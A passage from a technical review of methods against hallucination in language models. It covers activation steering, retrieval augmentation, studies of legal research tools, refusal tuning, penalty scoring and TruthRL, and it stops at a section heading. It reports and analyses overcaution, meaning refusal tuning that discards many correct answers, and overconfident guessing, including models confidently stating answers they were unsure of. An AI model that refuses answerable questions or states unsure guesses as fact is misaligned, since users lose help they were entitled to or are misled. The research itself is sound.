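where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "2012" a probability of 0.5 with the evidence and 0.6 without it, and gives "2014" 0.4 and 0.1. With α = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.5² / 0.6 = 0.42 for "2012" and 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for "2014", so the year in the evidence now leads by almost four to one.

This makes it a natural remedy when a model ignores the evidence it is given. But it roughly doubles the computation, and if the year is misprinted in the document, the method makes the model more likely to repeat the error. Kim and colleagues' results don't settle whether it works, because their questions came without documents. Lamba and colleagues' table of measured results includes no decoding methods.

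### Steering activations

Steering changes the model's hidden states while it writes. A developer first records the states for many true and false statements and finds a direction v that separates them, much as one would train a probe. During generation, a program then pushes selected states in the direction of the true statements:

h′ = h + α · v

The weights stay the same, and the method adds little computation. Lamba and colleagues cite gains of 32.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions can elicit common misconceptions, and 22.5 points for Vicuna, an open model from 2023.

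These are large improvements, but a model can do better on TruthfulQA by no longer repeating popular falsehoods, without recalling obscure dates any better. Lamba and colleagues also note a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. A large α can push the model towards cautious answers that contain little information, so a test of steering should report how many questions the model still answers.

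### How the surveys sort the methods

Later surveys build on a 2024 survey by Tonmoy and colleagues, which Alansari and Luqman describe as sorting methods into prompting, retrieval, self-refinement and decoding. Alansari and Luqman instead use the categories of prompting, retrieval, reasoning, and changes to the model or its training. They separate reasoning from prompting because reasoning methods structure and check the model's intermediate steps, while prompting changes only the input. They conclude that no single method is enough and that combining methods is more promising.

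*A Concise Review of Hallucinations in LLMs and their Mitigation* (Pulkundwar, Sonkar and colleagues, 2025), a short narrative review of about 25 works, also sorts methods by technique. Such lists help readers who already know which kind of method they want, but are little help in choosing one.

Lamba and colleagues group methods by whether they apply to the data, during training or at inference (when the model generates answers). They give the most detail on how they selected papers. They searched four databases for work from 2020 to 2025, found 157 candidates and kept 30. Of the 112 papers that passed the first screening, they removed 58 because they couldn't get the full text. That is surprisingly many for a field where most papers are free online, and it may have skewed the selection.

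Lamba and colleagues' scheme usefully links every mitigation method to a cause, but its stages are not fully distinct. They list retrieval under data, although the system fetches documents when it answers a question. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, class retrieval as an inference-time method.

Li and colleagues organise their survey by capability. Retrieval addresses knowledge-based hallucinations, and reasoning addresses logic-based ones. Agents, which plan and use tools over several steps, combine retrieval and reasoning. The survey cites at least 172 works, chosen by keyword search and relevance, and reports that less than 15% are preprints.

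This classification comes closest to letting readers choose a method by the cause of the hallucination. However, its knowledge-based group includes both missing facts and failure to use supplied facts, which need different remedies. The survey also concentrates on methods that make models more capable, so it offers little guidance on when a model should decline to answer.

### What the surveys' evidence can support

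None of this lets a reader rank the methods by how much hallucination they remove. Lamba and colleagues come closest with a table of 11 methods, but almost every method has its own benchmark and metric. Retrieval gains 10 points in exact-match accuracy on one question set, and model editing succeeds in 98.6% of edits. Training on AI feedback wins 71% of preference comparisons, which may have little to do with facts. The fact-checking result is a detection score, so it doesn't measure whether errors get corrected.

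Pulkundwar and colleagues' comparison is even harder to use. Their table lists factual errors as 15% for a retrieval method and 1% for prompting guided by formal rules. In every row, factual errors, "uncertain refusals" and "other errors" add up to 100%, so the figures seem to show each method's mix of errors rather than how often it fails. A method with a low share of factual errors could still be wrong most of the time.

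Kim and colleagues' re-test is more informative because it uses the same questions and models for every method, and it casts doubt on some earlier results. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to replies that expressed uncertainty, averaging 0.57 when the models could say "I don't know", compared with 0.42 for confabulations. They missed half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between methods. A benchmark that counts every wrong or unsure reply as a hallucination can therefore give a detector credit for flagging replies that already express uncertainty.

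Much of the surveys' evidence comes from old models. Lamba and colleagues illustrate several causes of hallucination with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and their search ended in 2025, so they include no models from 2026. Pulkundwar and colleagues compare GPT with BERT and T5 and report that BERT hallucinates less, but BERT is an encoder, which people don't normally use to write answers. Kim and colleagues tested only two small open models. The mechanisms probably still apply, but a team would need to measure the size of each effect again on the model it plans to use.

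The surveys also make few links between span detection and mitigation. Alansari and Luqman group detectors by the signal they use, such as uncertainty or retrieved text, and Lamba and colleagues group them by stage. Neither grouping separates detectors that mark words from those that judge a whole answer. Pesaranghader and Li connect detection to mitigation in a repeating cycle, and note that finding the faulty claim in a long answer requires splitting the answer into individual facts. Pulkundwar and colleagues list one method that links the two directly. It is for models that handle images, and it reduced hallucination by 34.8% using human feedback on segments of about 1,400 answers.

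### How often current models hallucinate

Current hallucination rates depend heavily on what the benchmark counts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on difficult factual questions and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

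Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Three different rates follow from these numbers:

- About 12% of all questions get a wrong answer.
- About 13% of its fully right or wrong answers are wrong.
- About 57% of the questions it fails to answer correctly get a wrong answer instead of an abstention or a partial answer.

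Artificial Analysis calls the last of these the hallucination rate. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. These models give wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, but their net scores are below the top three, which puts their accuracy at no more than about 66%. So Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers than they do, but also more wrong ones. Users who can check answers may prefer it, while a Gemini model may be safer for those who can't. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge.

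In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Version 1.1 has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the progress. The rates come from difficult questions answered from memory, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions without documents. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

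Rates for ordinary conversations are lower, but they also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from OpenAI for GPT-5.2, an older model. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A long answer contains many claims, so a low error rate per claim can still affect a good share of readers.

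Neither figure measures faithfulness to supplied documents. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has tracked this faithfulness since 2023 with its own detector. Tamber and colleagues (2025) report that models still frequently add unsupported details or contradict relevant documents. Vectara later replaced the leaderboard's dataset with a larger and harder one, so a higher hallucination rate on the new leaderboard doesn't mean a model got worse.

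Developers' own figures can also be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that each of OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra is the highest the model achieved at any effort setting, so a user who keeps one setting may not match all of them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

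## Retrieval augmentation

A model that never learned when a clinic opened can still give the right year if a program finds the clinic's records and adds them to the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named this method retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, when they combined a language model with a search over Wikipedia. Li and colleagues point out that the method also makes information easier to update, because replacing a document doesn't require retraining the model.

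### From documents to an answer

The program first splits the documents into passages, because whole documents are too long to search precisely. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) split about 114,000 research papers at their section boundaries into passages of 500 to 5,000 characters, kept tables whole, and put the section titles at the start of each passage. The titles help because a passage can otherwise fail to name its subject. If a program splits the clinic evidence between its two sentences, one passage reads only "It has 120 beds", and a search for the clinic may miss it.

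Next, the program indexes the passages. A keyword index finds exact words, which suits names and case numbers. A vector index represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, so a search for "founded" can find a passage that says "opened". Recski and colleagues use both.

The first search has to be fast, so it compares the question with vectors computed in advance. A slower model, called a reranker, can then read the question together with each candidate passage and put the best candidates at the top.

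The program also has to limit how much text it gives the model. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the retrieved text held enough information to answer the question. That share rose modestly when the limit went from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and barely changed when it went to 10,000. Irrelevant passages in a longer input can also distract the model, and it may overlook a fact in the middle.

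Finally, the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, cite one after each statement, and say so if they don't contain the answer.

### When to retrieve

The simplest system searches once, before the model starts writing. This works for answering a question like "When did the clinic open?" but not for writing a long answer whose later paragraphs need facts that the question doesn't mention.

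FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and runs a search if any token in the draft has a low probability. Suppose the draft is "The clinic opened in 2012" and the year has a probability of only 0.20. FLARE leaves out the year so that it doesn't steer the search, uses the rest of the sentence as the query, and has the model rewrite the sentence with the results. FLARE misses errors that the model gives a high probability, which is also the main weakness of detectors based on probabilities.

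Self-RAG, by Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), trains the model to decide when to search. The model writes special markers that trigger a search, and others that grade whether a passage is relevant and supports the sentence the model wrote. Training it this way requires access to the model's weights.

In an agent's search loop, the model plans a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This suits questions where one search depends on the result of another, such as finding a clinic's director and then the director's previous job. But it takes longer than a single search, and an early mistake can affect every later query.

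### How much retrieval helps

OpenAI tested the same models on the same prompts with and without web browsing. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each long answer and then checked them with a browsing tool. The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

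| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | With browsing | o3, no browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies, which are full of dates and names, but only a quarter to a third of the errors in explanations of concepts. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing, so the choice of model mattered even more than browsing did.

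Web search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly without the web, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives 95.1% with web search. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of the model's claims still contained errors with browsing enabled, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Newer models have improved, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) doesn't show how much browsing contributed.

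Fan and colleagues set a harder test. They asked difficult questions in four fields, followed each with two more questions, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then looked up the sources and read them in full where it could. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For code, the program instead looked for invented packages and functions and judged each response as a whole. These are the percentages hallucinated:

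| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's mainly because a true statement with a bad citation counts as hallucinated. A model without search has to cite from memory, so the comparison partly measures its recall of references. Search still clearly lowered the rates on research papers and medical guidelines. The two small increases, on law for GPT-5.2 and code for Opus 4.5, could be chance.

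Search was much better at fixing references than at fixing what the models wrote about them. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but the share of claims containing something the source didn't support only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining unsupported content to papers available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The judging program agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the content, so the exact rates are uncertain.

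### A field study of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) tested LexisNexis's tool and two from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. They registered more than 200 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete.

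| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

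All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more and exaggerated the benefit of retrieval.

These products have changed since 2024, but the questions are still difficult. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from this study, and the two models they tested with web search hallucinated in about a third of their claims. That figure is a share of claims, not answers, and comes from general models, so it doesn't show whether the legal products have improved.

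### Missing and outdated sources

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a February 2026 test of six models on BBC news questions, lists several ways that answering from retrieved documents can fail. The question may contain a wrong name, the retrieved document may lack the necessary fact, or the model may read the document's language poorly. Looking at the retrieved passages is the quickest way to tell these failures apart.

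Failed searches often return results that look relevant. Recski and colleagues generated a question from a 1991 paper on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. Their search returned passages from four other papers on parsing, and the 1991 paper wasn't among the top five results. All the passages used the right vocabulary, so the annotators had to read each one closely to judge whether it helped. A model given such passages may fill in the missing information from memory and cite one of them anyway.

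A wrong or outdated source is harder to notice because the answer can match it perfectly. In one case, Lexis+ AI said that a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land was in force, citing a court decision that mentions the law among the facts and then strikes it down. If the program had retrieved only the statement of facts, its answer would have matched the retrieved text and still been wrong.

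Storing each document's date and legal status helps, but hiding outdated sources can make errors harder to spot. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppresses citations to cases marked as overruled, which would keep a lawyer from seeing where the rule came from.

### Partial evidence and sufficient context

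Suppose someone asks how many beds the clinic had when it opened, and the evidence says that it opened in 2014 and now has 120 beds. The model should say that it doesn't know rather than answer "120", because nothing in the evidence shows that the number was the same in 2014.

Joren and colleagues say that a question Q and a retrieved text C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. The text must settle the question, so contradictory or inconclusive evidence is insufficient. A running system can use this definition because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. However, a text that answers the question with a misprinted year still counts as sufficient.

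Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to apply the definition of sufficient context, did so correctly on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort questions from existing benchmarks by whether their context was sufficient. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of questions lacked sufficient context.

Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For GPT-4o, the share fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 100% to 18.6%, but the model was probably reacting to the prompt when it declined every question, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of documents in general. Some of the change is welcome, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave wrong answers to many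 questions when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer them.

Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because models still answered 35 to 62% of these questions correctly. Sometimes they guessed on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes they supplied a missing fact from memory.

Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct:

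risk of error = σ(a · confidence + b · sufficient + c)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and a, b and c come from training on questions with known answers. The system abstains when the risk exceeds a chosen threshold. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, its answers were over 5 points more accurate with this method than with confidence alone. The method didn't help Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where the model was rarely right. It leaves the answering model unchanged, unlike training a model to abstain, which changes how it answers every question.

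### Evidence the model ignores

Even with sufficient context, the models in these tests gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. One possible cause is that knowledge from training overrides the evidence. Magesh and colleagues expect this in law when a special rule applies to a case but the training data contains far more text about the general rule. Recski and colleagues also name this as a cause, but neither group measured how often it happens.

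A team can test whether the model uses the evidence by changing a fact in a copy of it. If the team changes the year in the clinic's record to 2017 and the model still answers "2012", it isn't using the record. If the answer changes to "2017", the model is using the record, and the original error had another cause. Joren and colleagues found that some errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts that were all present, but in many cases they couldn't identify the cause.

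### Citations that don't support the sentence

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the cited statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the statement. For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited statements.

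When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining information from many pages.

The scoring rule may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has four sentences and its only citation was meant for the last one, the other three could fail even if the model made no mistake. Reports based on more searches may contain more such paragraphs.

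Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The difference between tests is a reason to compare systems only within one test. Tests also differ in whether they check that a source exists or that it supports the statement, and a system can do well on one check and badly on the other.

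### Why retrieval and span detection fit together

Once a program has retrieved the clinic's record, a detector only has to check whether "2012" agrees with the record, not whether it is true. Retrieval turns a question of factuality into one of faithfulness, which the evidence-based detectors described earlier can handle. Answers still need this check, since the models in RAGTruth added hallucinated spans to answers based on supplied passages.

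The system should save the exact passages the model received and give them to the detector. When a sentence cites a passage, the system can also run the detector on that passage alone. This reveals citations to the wrong source, even when another passage supports the statement.

Retrieval can also help check answers that a model wrote from memory. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct hallucinations, and made them uncertain less often. The weaker models gained more, but even with search, some did worse than the best models did without it.

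A detector may mark a span only because the search missed a page that supports it, so it is worth searching again for that statement before deleting it. Outdated sources are a more serious problem, because the detector will pass an answer that repeats their errors, and only a better source can expose those errors.

### Answering only with quotations

The strictest option is to let the model choose text but not write any. Recski and colleagues' system answers a question with passages copied word for word from research papers. Its extractor resembles an encoder tagger, but it takes the question and a retrieved passage as input and marks useful words instead of hallucinated ones. It should mark nothing if the passage contains nothing useful.

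Recski and colleagues trained this 150-million-parameter extractor on about 21,000 examples labelled by a larger model. They tested it on 100 question-passage pairs that they had labelled themselves. In 53 of the pairs, the passage contained nothing relevant.

| Extractor | Precision (words) | Recall (words) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor (150M) | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, prompted | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
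| Mistral Small, prompted for whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

The small trained extractor returned nothing for 60 passages, while Mistral returned nothing for only 35, so the extractor is better at ignoring irrelevant search results. Its lead in F1 is less certain because the test contains only 20 different questions and the researchers used the same test to choose the extractor's threshold.

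Quotation prevents the system from inventing text, but it can still mislead. A quotation may come from an outdated document, or give one side's argument in a court case without the judge's reply. It can also leave out a necessary condition. The trained extractor misses more than half of the relevant words.

Readers also have to do more of the work. Someone who asks how old the clinic is will get "The clinic opened in 2014" and must calculate its age. Someone who asks a question that requires comparing five papers will get excerpts from each and must compare them. This is reasonable for a lawyer or researcher who needs the exact wording and would read the source anyway, but it suits few of the questions people ask a general assistant.

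## Training a model to say it does not know

If no available document gives the year a clinic opened, retrieval can't help, and the best reply is "I don't know." Models often guess instead, partly because nearly every question in their training data comes with an answer. Refusal tuning adds training examples in which the response expresses uncertainty.

### How refusal tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, start with a set of questions whose correct answers they have.

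1. The model answers each question once, before any fine-tuning.
2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones. Questions the model got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. The program turns each question into a training example with the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to produce both the answer and the statement after it.

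If the model said that the clinic opened in 2012 when it actually opened in 2014, the new training example would read "2014. I am unsure." A variant leaves out the answer and keeps only the admission of uncertainty. Including the answer lets a user see the model's best guess along with a warning, but it also trains the model on facts it didn't know, which has its own risks.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the tuned models' answers by confidence and measured how well the ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, average precision for LLaMA-13B was 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel, another set of factual questions, the two methods scored almost equally on subjects that were in the training data. On other subjects, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning with the 13B model (77.3 against 64.1) but lower with the 7B model (74.6 against 78.1).

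They also report accuracy on the questions the model answered. This accuracy can be high even when the model declines many questions it could have answered correctly. For example, a model that answers ten easy questions and declines the other 990 could score 100%.

### What counts as known

A single answer is a poor test of whether a model knows something. If a model gives the right year in six out of ten samples, one sample has a 40% chance of putting the question in the uncertain set. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version that asks the model each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This raised average precision in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it labels half the questions as uncertain no matter how much the model knows, and it labels a question as certain if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

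In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison. They sampled 256 answers per question and counted a question as unknown only if all of them were wrong. This makes it very easy for a question to count as known. A model that guesses the right year 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 tries. If it does, the training would teach it to answer rather than say it does not know.

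The wording of the question matters too. Kim and colleagues use about ten rewordings of a question to tell missing knowledge from knowledge used inconsistently. The resulting labels agreed well with labels from 30 rewordings (a kappa of about 0.8). A team preparing data for refusal tuning could use the same procedure, though it should require more than one correct reply.

Even careful labels apply only to the model that produced them. If a team reuses a small model's labels to train a larger one, the larger model will learn to decline questions it can answer. The labels also become outdated during training, as the model learns some answers and forgets others.

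### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Ordinary fine-tuning can increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. A likely explanation is that unfamiliar examples also teach the model to guess. A model that doesn't know when the clinic opened can learn the date from "It opened in 2014", but it can also learn to state dates without any basis, and then do so on other questions.

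Wei and colleagues found results consistent with this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it without documents on four question sets. On average, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and abstentions fell from 14.8% to zero. The lost abstentions can account for about two thirds of the increase in wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from unfamiliar facts, because the training set mixed them with familiar ones.

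### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On 1,000 questions where a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses earns about 100 points and gives about 900 false answers, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who select and train models for high scores end up with models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric can rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

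Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
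|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or decline to answer. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

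*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to show how misleading accuracy can be.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
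| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its guesses also show that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

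### Objections to penalty scoring

According to OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy and web search won't eliminate the problem by themselves, because some questions will always be unanswerable. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

A more practical objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are more realistic, and that one penalty can't represent the harm of every error. Overstating how many people a lift can carry, for example, is more dangerous than inventing the meaning of an acronym. They still favor stating a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because every model then faces the same known rule. A developer could also put a suitable threshold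 in the instructions for a particular product, provided that the model follows it.

Current models follow such thresholds only loosely. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalties, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Benchmarks may not be the main cause, either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another incentive to guess, which comes from training on human preferences. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the paper notes, and reward models trained on their choices inherit this preference. Changing how benchmarks score abstention would leave that incentive in place.

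There is also no proof that new scoring rules would change what developers do. The 2026 paper tests whether the rules would favour a simple safeguard, in which the model abstains if two of its answers disagree. With the usual prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The safeguard also scored higher when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but there it picked the better of two answers and never abstained. The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but it can't show that models would hallucinate less if leaderboards adopted the rules.

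### Rewards with three values

The same scoring idea can guide training. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Like RL4HS, TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares each output's reward with the average for its group.

Suppose the model answers the question about the clinic four times, with one correct year, one "I don't know" and two wrong years. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.25. Abstaining scores above this average and gets an advantage of +0.3, so it becomes more likely. If two of the years are correct and one is wrong, the average is +0.25 and the advantage of abstaining is −0.3. The model therefore learns to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. No one has to label questions as known or unknown, because each group of outputs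 reflects what the model can do at that point in training.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. In the experiments, training with this reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B when it received retrieved documents:

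| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-value reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-value reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by almost two thirds and still gave more correct answers than the untrained model. The two-value reward produced the most correct answers, 7.8 points more than TruthRL, but it also produced 28.9 points more wrong answers.

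Wei and colleagues also tested whether fixed labels become outdated during training. They marked the questions that the model couldn't answer before training, then rewarded it only for abstaining on them, even if it later found the right answer. Adding this rule to TruthRL lowered the average net score (correct minus wrong answers) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels, which don't change as the model learns. The drop is small, but it suggests that the extra labelling brings no benefit here.

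Changing the reward for abstaining changes the threshold. With a reward of a, a guess pays only if its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with retrieved documents on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

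They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they compare the models by net score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. That trade may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a quiz.

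### Lost correct answers

A model that refuses too often can still have a very low hallucination rate. This problem is clearest when the model has to answer from memory, without documents. The next table gives Wei and colleagues' averages for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting, with an added row for a model that never answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | −38.7 |
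| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | −1.5 |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 5.7 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

R-Tuning removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones. Wei and colleagues write that such methods reduce hallucination with little or no loss of accuracy. That is true of their results with documents, but not of these results. TruthRL gave almost the same share of wrong answers as R-Tuning and nearly twice as many correct ones, which the hallucination rate alone would not show. The net score has limits too, since it ranks R-Tuning below a model that never answers.

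A report on refusal tuning should include all three shares so that a team can apply its own penalty for wrong answers. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, TruthRL's score in the table falls to −20.1, well below the score for never answering.

### Refusing the wrong questions

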